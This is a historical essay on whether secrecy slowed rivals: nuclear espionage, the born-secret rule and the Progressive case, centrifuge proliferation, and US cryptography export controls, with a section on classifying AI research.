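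The best-documented delay involved thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that the US Navy had been developing since before 1942. Groves knew by December 1942 that a naval laboratory was running a pilot plant, but the Manhattan Project showed no interest until June 1944. Szilard testified that at least two scientists then broke the rules to tell Oppenheimer's laboratory about it, and that the laboratory officially requested information it already had. An army representative later said the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Secrecy kept the information from people who might have seen its value sooner, but it was not the whole reason for the delay, since Groves knew of the pilot plant.

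Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to make an exception at Los Alamos, where the leaders of research divisions met regularly to discuss their problems. This presumably sped up the work, but it also gave more people a view of the whole design.

### The Smyth Report and the spies

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It described the organisation of the work, the basic physics and the main ways of producing bomb material. By the end of 1946 it had sold more than 103,000 copies, and Soviet scientists were reading it in translation. Officials reasoned that everything in it was either already known to specialists, bound to come out soon, or of no use in building a bomb. They also wanted to show the project's scientists how much they could safely say.

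But readers could build on what the Smyth Report disclosed. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, held a series of seminars in the autumn of 1945 to work out as much as they could about it from the report and pre-war papers. Their manuscript described, in simplified form, a principle of bomb design that the government kept classified until 1951. One official accused them of having seen secret reports. They had reconstructed an idea but were still very far from having a weapon.

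The Soviet Union had more detailed help from two physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team, described the plutonium bomb. He also reported a troublesome property of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have discovered themselves because they had no samples to test. Theodore Hall was 19 when he gave Moscow design information, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. Hall was useful as a second source because the Soviet government had suspected that its first reports were too good to be true.

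The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that two historians had identified another spy, Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. The public did not learn of his role for some 70 years.

### Why the stolen design took four years

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Yuli Khariton, its chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Even so, the test came four years after Stalin made the bomb his highest priority in August 1945. The Americans, who had no design to copy, took three years and nine months to get from Roosevelt's October 1941 decision to expedite the work to their first test.

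The comparison is not entirely fair, since the war had devastated the Soviet Union. But a shortage of material was the main thing that delayed Kurchatov. In August 1945 his government did not know where it would find enough uranium. Soviet investigators had discovered about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this find alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in East Germany in 1946. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet programme, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

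Kurchatov's engineers then had to turn the uranium into plutonium. They started the experimental reactor in December 1946, but problems with plutonium production forced them to shut down a reactor for a year. The alternative, enriching uranium, yielded no highly enriched material until 1951. Fuchs could offer little help with plutonium production because, as Shapin notes, he seems to have known little about it.

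The Soviet scientists also had to acquire tacit knowledge. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that they used Fuchs's data as a goal and as a check on their own results, not as a blueprint. Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from, so many of his staff repeated work without knowing that spies had already supplied the answer. The government also brought some 200 German specialists to the Soviet Union. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal and became a Hero of Socialist Labor after the test.

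### Forecasts and the time saved by espionage

American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet bomb to come later than it did. The table compares the main forecasts with the actual date. The American and British forecasts come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the scientists' from Shapin, and Kurchatov's from Holloway.

| Forecaster | Expected date of first Soviet bomb | Error |
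|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| US intelligence, July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 earliest | Nearly 4 years too late for the most probable date |
| British intelligence | By January 1951 | Up to 16 months too late |
| American scientists, after Hiroshima | Perhaps within five years | Up to a year too late |
| Kurchatov's first schedule | 1947 | About 2 years too early |

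The American forecast became more precise but less accurate. Analysts repeated it five days before the test and, according to the National Security Archive, again in September, three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb.

The analysts' main mistake was to treat the Soviet uranium supply as fixed, when a determined government could find more. They relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little uranium, and assumed that the shortage would cancel out any benefit from spies or German scientists. They trusted the surveys even though a source at an East German chemical works reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal that they knew was used in processing uranium. The whole United States made no more than 5 tons of the metal a year.

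Steury adds that the analysts used the American timetable as their guide and gave too little weight to what the Soviet scientists had learned from others. This included information from espionage and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets are similar but imprecise. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had saved them one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists later cited estimates that all the spies together saved about two years. Holloway believed that stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary.

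If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, stopping every spy would have lengthened the gap between the American and Soviet tests from four years to about five or six. Most of the gap came from finding uranium, building reactors and learning to run them, which the Soviet Union had to do even with the design.

### What one case can show about delay

The Soviet bomb shows that a government can lose a design and still keep its lead for years, but not how much of that lead came from secrecy. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the best argument for nuclear secrecy is that it adds time or expense to a rival's programme and leaves more room for diplomacy. He found the argument reasonable but hard to support with evidence. In his view, whether a country had written information does not usually explain why its pursuit of nuclear weapons succeeded or failed.

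The four-year lag also applies only to a rival like the Soviet Union, which had excellent physicists, a large territory to search for ore and a ruler willing to spend whatever the bomb required. A poorer state with the same documents would probably have taken much longer. For a technology that needs no mines or reactors, the design might be most of what a rival lacks, and a leak would matter far more.

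The delay did not produce a defence either. Many scientists hoped that governments would use the years of American monopoly to place atomic energy under international control. The United States made a proposal in 1946, the Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on all atomic weapons, and neither side accepted the other's terms. That same year, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which relied on controlling information.

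## The "born secret" rule and the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on making fissionable material and on using it to generate power. Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, and officials can only choose whether to release it. This reading of the law is known as "born secret" or "born classified".

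The rule was new because it classified information by subject, whoever the author was. Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that private citizens could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it, because they lacked a security clearance. Harris (2021) writes in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's history, that the rule in principle applied even to scientists in allied countries such as Britain. It caused few disputes at first because the government owned nearly all the country's fissionable material and ran the plants and laboratories, so most atomic information came from people who had already agreed to keep it secret. The difficult cases involved magazines and private companies.

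The first draft of the law left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but Congress found the line between them too hard to draw. Then, in early 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. According to Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, General Groves had leaked the news while the committee was at work, and without the leak Restricted Data might never have existed. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that probably about three people wrote the clause. Oppenheimer had favoured controlling nuclear materials more than the knowledge in documents.

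A second Atomic Energy Act replaced the first in 1954, when the government wanted American companies and friendly countries to build nuclear reactors. It kept the born-secret rule and added weapon design to the information it covered, but made it easier to release information. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could declassify something only if publishing it would not adversely affect national defence. The 1954 Act allowed release if publication posed no "undue risk", and required officials to keep reviewing what they could release.

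Officials can remove information from the Restricted Data category by declassifying it or by moving it to a different secret category. Facts about the military use of weapons, such as where the armed forces store them, can become "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still secret despite its name. Harris describes how the commission also stretched the rules by covertly applying the "Restricted" label to information that might damage its position, including experiments in which American scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge. The Energy Department, which later took over the commission's secrets, declassified information about these experiments after Hazel O'Leary became its head in 1993.

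### Attempts to take information back

In March 1950, *Scientific American* was printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, who wanted the government to reconsider building one. The Atomic Energy Commission telegraphed the magazine to stop. As Alfred McCoy recounts in *Scientific American*, the two sides agreed on some cuts, and the printers melted down the type for the cut passages. Donald Miller, who had helped relaunch the magazine in 1948, suggested burning the 3,000 copies already printed, and the commission's security officers agreed. The publisher, Gerard Piel, then telephoned *The New York Times*, which put the story on its front page.

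The commission had seen the article because Bethe had circulated a draft, so his colleagues had the material too. Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reports that Piel said some of the deleted statements had already appeared in print. The magazine had to cut four technical paragraphs, but the original text is now available through MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*. The burning also could not have protected the key idea behind the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not work out until 1951.

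In the 1970s the government released weapons secrets by mistake. From 1971 to 1976 it declassified nearly 1.5 million documents, taking shortcuts and using some reviewers who did not understand what they were reading, according to *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) by GAO, Congress's auditor. One very sensitive document was open to the public at the Los Alamos library from July 1975 until May 1979. The library had no record of who had read or copied it, so officials could remove the document but could not trace its contents. GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reports that about 6 percent of one group of rechecked documents should have stayed secret.

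A larger search followed in the 1990s, after a presidential order led agencies to open old records in bulk. The Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) covers an audit of about 948,000 pages. Staff found that documents totaling about 14,890 of those pages, or 1.6 percent, had been wrongly released. When staff examined another 28 million pages at the National Archives, the department reported only 60 pages of nuclear secrets, about two per million. The first audit presumably covered the records where mistakes were most likely.

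The department had compelling evidence in only one case that somebody had obtained and used the secrets. A researcher had used information about American nuclear weapons stationed in a foreign country in the early 1950s, which had nothing to do with weapon design. The lack of other known cases is only weak evidence that nobody else benefited, since a foreign government that copied a file would be unlikely to announce it. The audits were probably more useful for containment than for recall. According to the Department of Energy, staff also stopped about 22,500 pages that agencies were about to release, so there were no public copies of those pages to recover.

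The same thing happened online in 2006. The US government had put captured Iraqi documents on a public website, hoping outsiders would help analyse them. Some of the documents described Iraq's nuclear weapons research before the 1991 Gulf War. Officials closed the site in November, after *The New York Times* asked about weapons experts' concerns. Iraqi scientists and international inspectors had known the contents for years, and anyone who had downloaded the files could keep them.

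For decades the government held that it could not reclassify Restricted Data after declassifying it. Then India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and officials came to believe that earlier releases had helped other countries more than expected. In 1981 Congress gave the Energy Department power to restrict some unclassified nuclear information. But Quist notes that the department's regulations exempt documents already widely available, for example in public or university libraries. The officials who wrote the rules had accepted that recalling such documents was no longer practical.

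### The Progressive case

The government made its most serious attempt to stop publication in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little training in physics and no security clearance, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Wilson, Morland interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Teller. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish the account to show that nuclear secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of an important debate.

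*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) gives the judge's account of the dispute. On February 27 the magazine delivered a copy of the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. On March 2 an official told the editors that parts were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors decided on March 7 to publish in full unless a court stopped them. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication.

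Under the government's theory, it did not matter that Morland had never seen a classified document. Goodale's *'Born Classified'* (1979) explained to lawyers at the time that, under this theory, officials did not have to show that they had classified the information or that anyone had leaked it. The article only had to fit the Act's definition, and the publisher had to have reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

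Warren had to rely largely on written statements from experts, who disagreed. Bethe, whose article the commission had censored in 1950, now supported the government. He said that Morland had described the weapon's essential design and that he knew of no such description in public sources. One of the magazine's experts used Bethe's 1950 article as a public source.

Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left an elementary step out of their work on chain reactions, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to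 him that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed.

He then reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but people could repair that damage later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On March 26, after a last offer to appoint mediators failed, he issued a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, it was the first prior restraint of its kind in American history.

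The judge's reasoning from the evidence to that conclusion was weak. He found that publication could shorten the time certain countries needed to build the weapon, but he called the harm irreparable without estimating how much time a country would save or how likely it was to use the bomb. His order was easier to defend as a temporary measure, because a court could lift the injunction later but could not recover every copy of the magazine once it was distributed.

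Others soon repeated what Morland had done. Parker's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* (2009) reports that physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to point out the published sources. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers later printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* recounts that the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but that *The Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed Hansen's letter in full on September 16.

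The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. An appeals court cancelled the injunction, and *The Progressive* published its article in November, six months later than planned.

No higher court, including the Supreme Court, has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when officials use it against a publisher. Parker says that Warren's opinion still offers a precedent, but Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that other courts do not have to follow it. In 1998, the Energy Department issued regulations that made the rule harder to apply to private citizens. Under them, only the secretary or deputy secretary can decide that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. According to Quist, the first such decision came in June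 2001 and covered a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

### How the lawsuit confirmed the secret

To a large extent, the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it, a possibility Wilson raises. Before the case, a foreign scientist could find several conflicting ideas about hydrogen bombs in public sources and had no easy way to tell which was right. Without the case, Morland's account would have been one more amateur's guess.

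The lawsuit removed much of that doubt. To win, the government had to argue that the article contained genuine secrets. Warren stated in his public findings that the open literature suggested several possible designs but did not correctly describe the American type, and that the article was more accurate than anything yet published. *The Progressive* printed excerpts from the statements to the court. In *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert says that the article contains a significant amount of properly classified information. The editors had asked the Energy Department to check the article's accuracy, and they got most of the answer from the public court case.

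Officials also feared that the case had caused more direct leaks. According to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from September 1979, government experts were particularly upset because they believed someone had leaked material from the government's secret filings.

Government silence would also have had a drawback, because the magazine would have published the article. But readers would have had less reason to believe it, and fewer people would have looked for the same sources. If a leaked design helps a rival mainly by showing which idea to pursue, an official objection can provide much of the same help.

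### How the hydrogen bomb spread

By 1979 the secret was no longer confined to the United States. Five states had successfully tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, the type at issue in the case.

| State | First successful two-stage test | Years after the American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1, 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | November 22, 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | November 8, 1957 | 5.0 |
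| China | June 17, 1967 | 14.6 |
| France | August 24, 1968 | 15.8 |

Soviet physicists seem to have found the central idea themselves in 1954. The British arrested Klaus Fuchs in early 1950, before Teller and Ulam had their idea, so he could not have passed it on. Some Western writers have suspected that Soviet scientists learned something from the debris of American tests, but the scientists denied this. British scientists developed their hydrogen bomb before the United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, though they knew such a bomb was possible and could study debris from other countries' tests. Chinese accounts also describe an independent discovery, but outsiders cannot check them properly.

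France had better-documented help. Its scientists had several competing ideas, and some of the scientists later recalled that William Cook, a senior British weapons scientist, let them know in 1967 which was right. France tested a hydrogen bomb the following year. This is the best evidence for Warren's argument about blind alleys, because a small hint apparently saved a capable country a lot of time.

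France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while China took less than three. American secrecy applied to both, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the priority each government gave to the work.

No rush of new hydrogen bombs followed Morland's article. India announced a hydrogen bomb test in 1998, but outside experts dispute that it worked as intended. North Korea announced one in 2017, 38 years after the article. Nobody has shown that either country learned anything important from the article. It may have saved somebody time without leaving evidence, but it did not quickly add members to what Warren called the thermonuclear club, as he had feared.

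### The gas centrifuge

Secrecy was less effective with the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. A centrifuge plant is smaller than the plants the United States built during the war, uses much less electricity and is easier to hide. A government that masters centrifuges has therefore solved much of the materials problem that slowed Stalin's programme.

The United States classified its centrifuge work in 1960 and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. By then Soviet engineers had working machines. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had helped develop them as a Soviet prisoner, had returned to the West in 1956 and reproduced the design at the University of Virginia. German and Dutch groups had their own projects, and Japan also developed centrifuges. In 1970 the West German, Dutch and British governments agreed to form a shared enrichment business,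 which became Urenco.

The secrecy rule restrained American companies more than foreign researchers, who continued their work. Four American firms had permission to do private research on centrifuges, but the commission asked them to stop in the mid-to-late 1960s, and Quist reports that they all complied.

The Dutch secrets then leaked through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a subcontractor in the Netherlands in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home in 1975. He also knew which European companies made the parts. Pakistan used this knowledge in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before Western governments exposed it in 2003 and 2004.

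Outside help did not guarantee success. Libya bought many parts but never had a working enrichment plant, while Pakistan, which had far more engineers and a government determined to match India, succeeded. But a supplier who could offer designs, components and advice together left each buyer with fewer problems to solve alone. Controls on documents could do little to stop such sales, and customs officers had to look for industrial parts that seemed ordinary.

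### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Mark and Scher mention this number, and the lack of any known nuclear-armed terrorist group, as possible indirect evidence that the secrecy laws worked.

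Wellerstein doubts that secrecy is the main reason some states have failed to get the bomb. He attributes their failures to causes such as politics, cost, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s supports his view, since young physicists without access to secrets produced a credible design for an atomic bomb.

The need for enriched uranium or plutonium has been a bigger obstacle, but it doesn't explain why Japan and Germany have no bomb. Both have for decades had the industry and scientists to build one, and Japan owns tonnes of separated plutonium. They chose to rely on American protection and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Sweden gave up its weapons programme, South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

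Lack of demand therefore seems to best explain why most of the countries Kennedy might have had in mind did not build a bomb. Treaties and alliances helped keep demand low, since a government has less need for a bomb if it trusts its neighbours not to get one. The difficulty of getting materials matters most for poorer states and terrorists, who may want a bomb badly but cannot make the fuel. Secrecy may still have contributed by making a bomb harder to build, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors, and nine cases are too few to do so confidently.

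Defenders of design secrecy make more modest claims. The Energy Department argued in its 1999 report that old designs deserve protection because they are often simpler, so a country with enough nuclear material could build one more easily than a modern weapon. Official data can also give foreign designers more confidence in a design they have not tested, and analysts can combine details from several documents. These arguments are strongest for a country that has the material but few experienced designers.

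Wellerstein has some sympathy for the officials who decide such cases, because releasing one technical fact rarely brings a large benefit and the worst outcome could be terrible. He finds some truth in a remark by Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that "a secret once released is released forever". In the 1950s the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that usually opposed secrecy, held back information about the hydrogen bomb, knowing that it could publish the information later but never withdraw it.

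But officials who apply this reasoning to every document will accumulate an enormous number of secrets, most of them unimportant. Wellerstein thinks this secrecy discouraged public debate and contributed to the size of the American arsenal. He also found that people inside the system were poor judges of what outsiders already knew, which helps explain why the Energy Department misjudged how easily others could repeat Morland's work.

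### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher consider whether the Atomic Energy Act could be a model for controlling AI. Under such a scheme, the government would classify research that might help someone build a dangerous system, even if a private company or a university had produced it, and researchers could publish only what officials had released. They offer it as an example of a policy that could reduce the risks, but don't say that governments should prioritize it. Congress would first have to pass a new law, since no agency now has this authority.

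The case for secrecy is in one way stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Wellerstein exempts software from his doubts about written information, because the code of a computer virus is already the finished weapon. If AI research led as directly to a usable system, containing the information would give more protection than containing a bomb blueprint does. It would also be harder, since Mark and Scher accept that AI requires less specialised equipment and that researchers can share their work from personal computers. Companies and universities in many countries already do this research, so a born-secret rule for AI would start from a position closer to the centrifuge's than to the bomb's in 1946.

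The main legal objection is free speech. A government order that stopped a scientist from publishing would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Warren thought the government had shown this in 1979, but by then people knew what nuclear weapons could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, so a court might find the danger too speculative.

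Mark and Scher expect courts to distinguish between kinds of AI information. The algorithms that researchers write and discuss are probably protected speech, but model weights probably are not, because they instruct a machine and do not express ideas to people. A court that would strike down a ban on research papers might therefore uphold a law against releasing dangerous weights. To enforce a ban on papers, officials would also have to explain in court which result was dangerous and why. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors already avoid some leak cases because a trial could reveal more secrets.

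## Controls on cryptography from the 1970s to December 2026

Cryptography is a harder test of containment than nuclear physics because anyone who understands a cipher can program it into an ordinary computer, while a stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium. Until the 1970s the subject was largely the domain of the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), and the government classified the most advanced techniques. Then academics and companies took it up. Over the next fifty years American officials tried to restrict first their papers, then their products and, in 2026, the discoveries of AI companies.

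### Two secrets that outsiders rediscovered

With older ciphers, both sides need the same secret key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt it. Two people who have never met can then write to each other privately.

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, argued in a secret report of January 1970 that people could exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Neither he nor his colleagues had a practical way to do it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ that autumn, heard about the idea and worked out a method in an evening. It worked because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from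 the product. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, which lets two people agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ made little use of either method, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of this work. In November 1976 they published the general idea, along with a method that matched Williamson's. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had already devised a cruder scheme in 1974. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ admitted only in December 1997 that its staff had been first, and by then ordinary web browsers used the technique.

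The other secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ, which can reveal the key. IBM researchers knew about it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's standard for sensitive but unclassified data. One of them, Don Coppersmith, explained twenty years later that IBM had consulted the NSA and kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack. Eli Biham and Shamir published the attack in 1990.

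| Discovery | First found in secret | First published by outsiders | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | November 1976 | 6.8 years |
| Method based on prime numbers | GCHQ, November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | November 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

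As far as anyone knows, leaks did not help the outsiders, so tighter security would not have kept these secrets any longer. The lags probably differ so much because companies connecting their computers needed a way to share keys, whereas few people outside government had the training or a reason to attack ciphers until DES gave them a target. The table cannot include any techniques that agencies still keep secret, which would have the longest lags.

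Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret made distrust of DES harder to dispel and left other ciphers vulnerable. The National Research Council notes that the NSA's role in designing DES and the cut in key length from 128 bits to 56 made people suspect a hidden weakness. The shorter key did weaken the cipher, but some of the NSA's other changes seem to have strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis. The agency could not say so without revealing the attack. Designers elsewhere went on publishing ciphers with no protection against it, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987 that Biham and Shamir broke.

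### Attempts to restrain research

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that cryptography papers at a coming conference might break the export laws, which covered technical information as well as equipment. Foreigners could hear or read the papers, so on this view an academic could "export" an idea without leaving the country. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own. After consulting Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' work himself at the conference in October to spare them the risk of prosecution.

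The government next used patent law, which lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. In April 1978 it issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both went to the press, and officials lifted the orders within months.

Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government wanted the same "born classified" power over cryptography that it claimed over atomic energy. They call the effort "a dramatic failure". The NSA had asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to study the problem, hoping it would recommend legal restraints. The council's study group proposed only that authors could send their papers to the NSA for comment before publication. Davida, a member of the group,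 thought even that went too far.

According to the National Research Council, the scheme for submitting cryptography papers to the NSA for review began in 1980 and was still running in 1996. By then the NSA had asked for only a few changes. Either few of the papers contained anything dangerous or researchers did not submit the most sensitive ones, and the published record does not show which.

Funding was another possible means of control. When Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant in 1980, the NSA offered to take over the funding of all unclassified research on cryptography, which would have let it review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund such work.

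Unlike the early atomic secrets, these ideas came from universities. Diffie and Hellman had published the central one, public-key cryptography, eight months before Meyer wrote his letter.

### Ciphers as munitions

Officials had more success controlling products. American law put ciphers on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, so a company needed a separate licence for each sale abroad and had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau explain that this was nearly unworkable in ordinary business, because approval took weeks or months and a manufacturer selling through dealers might never learn who the customers were. Officials could also refuse a licence even if the buyer could get an equally good product from another country.

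The export rules weakened encryption inside the United States too, although Congress never restricted its use there. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second, stronger version for Americans would have cost extra to build and would have had to work with the weaker one. It would also have shown foreign customers that they were getting weaker encryption. Most companies did not think domestic demand justified a second version.

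In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. Each further bit doubles the work. A 56-bit DES key would have kept the same computer busy 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long, which is about 5,500 years. (Purpose-built machines were much faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used one to find a DES key in less than three days.)

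A 40-bit key was too weak to protect business plans or personnel files, but it could still frustrate the NSA. People who intercept messages on a large scale have a fraction of a second to decide whether each one is worth recording. When almost nobody uses encryption, an encrypted message stands out and they can store it for later. Diffie and Landau think this sorting would become very difficult if even a few percent of the world's messages were encrypted, however weakly. So the NSA did not need to stop people from learning how ciphers worked, as long as few people used them.

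The government also tried offering its own cipher. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which used a stronger, classified cipher. Each telephone with the chip had a spare key that law enforcement could obtain. Nearly all the public comments opposed the chip. The government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994, but few people bought it.

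### Source code in print and in court

In 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to this. MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not dispute that the American constitution protected a book. In 1997, because of the export rules, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and did a lot of tedious proofreading to rebuild the program legally.

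Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, asked the courts to decide whether source code in electronic form had the same protection. He wanted to publish a cipher online without a licence and argued that the export rules were a prior restraint on speech. He won in a district court in 1996 and again in an appeals court in 1999 (Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*). The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but they never did, because new export rules had come out in the meantime and the government persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. As with *The Progressive*, officials relaxed their position before the Supreme Court could rule.

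### The end of the export rules

Opponents of the rules argued that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, and they counted products to support this claim. The security company Trusted Information Systems began keeping a list in 1993. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. These counts are good evidence that the knowledge had spread, but weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, because they don't show how well the products worked or how many people used them.

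In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had received security clearances for the study, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The Clinton administration did not change course immediately, and in 1998 it persuaded other governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, to exempt only weaker mass-market ciphers from controls. But European support for the controls faded after reports that the United States and its allies were intercepting commercial communications in Europe. By 1999 a bill to loosen the rules had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and in September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would loosen them itself.

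The rule of January 14, 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length. They still needed approval to sell other products to foreign governments or to export custom-built equipment for national telephone networks, which were the NSA's main target. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise. They attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a large demand for encryption, and to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Foreign programmers could now add encryption to an American operating system that had been exported without it. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would not be secure enough until manufacturers could sell strong encryption to everyone.

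### What the controls slowed

Diffie and Landau conclude that for fifty years export controls were meant to prevent the widespread use of cryptography, and that they succeeded for forty. Both opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted to sell abroad, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the controls' success. In their account, the government failed to contain knowledge of strong ciphers from the late 1970s on, but it helped to keep most people from using them for about another twenty years.

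It is uncertain how much export rules slowed the spread of encryption. Diffie and Landau point out that encryption was also hard to build into communication systems, expensive to set up and of little use until most other people had it. These obstacles seem to have been large, because encryption spread slowly even after the export rules were relaxed in 2000. According to Mozilla, encrypted pages did not make up half of those loaded in its Firefox browser until January 2017.

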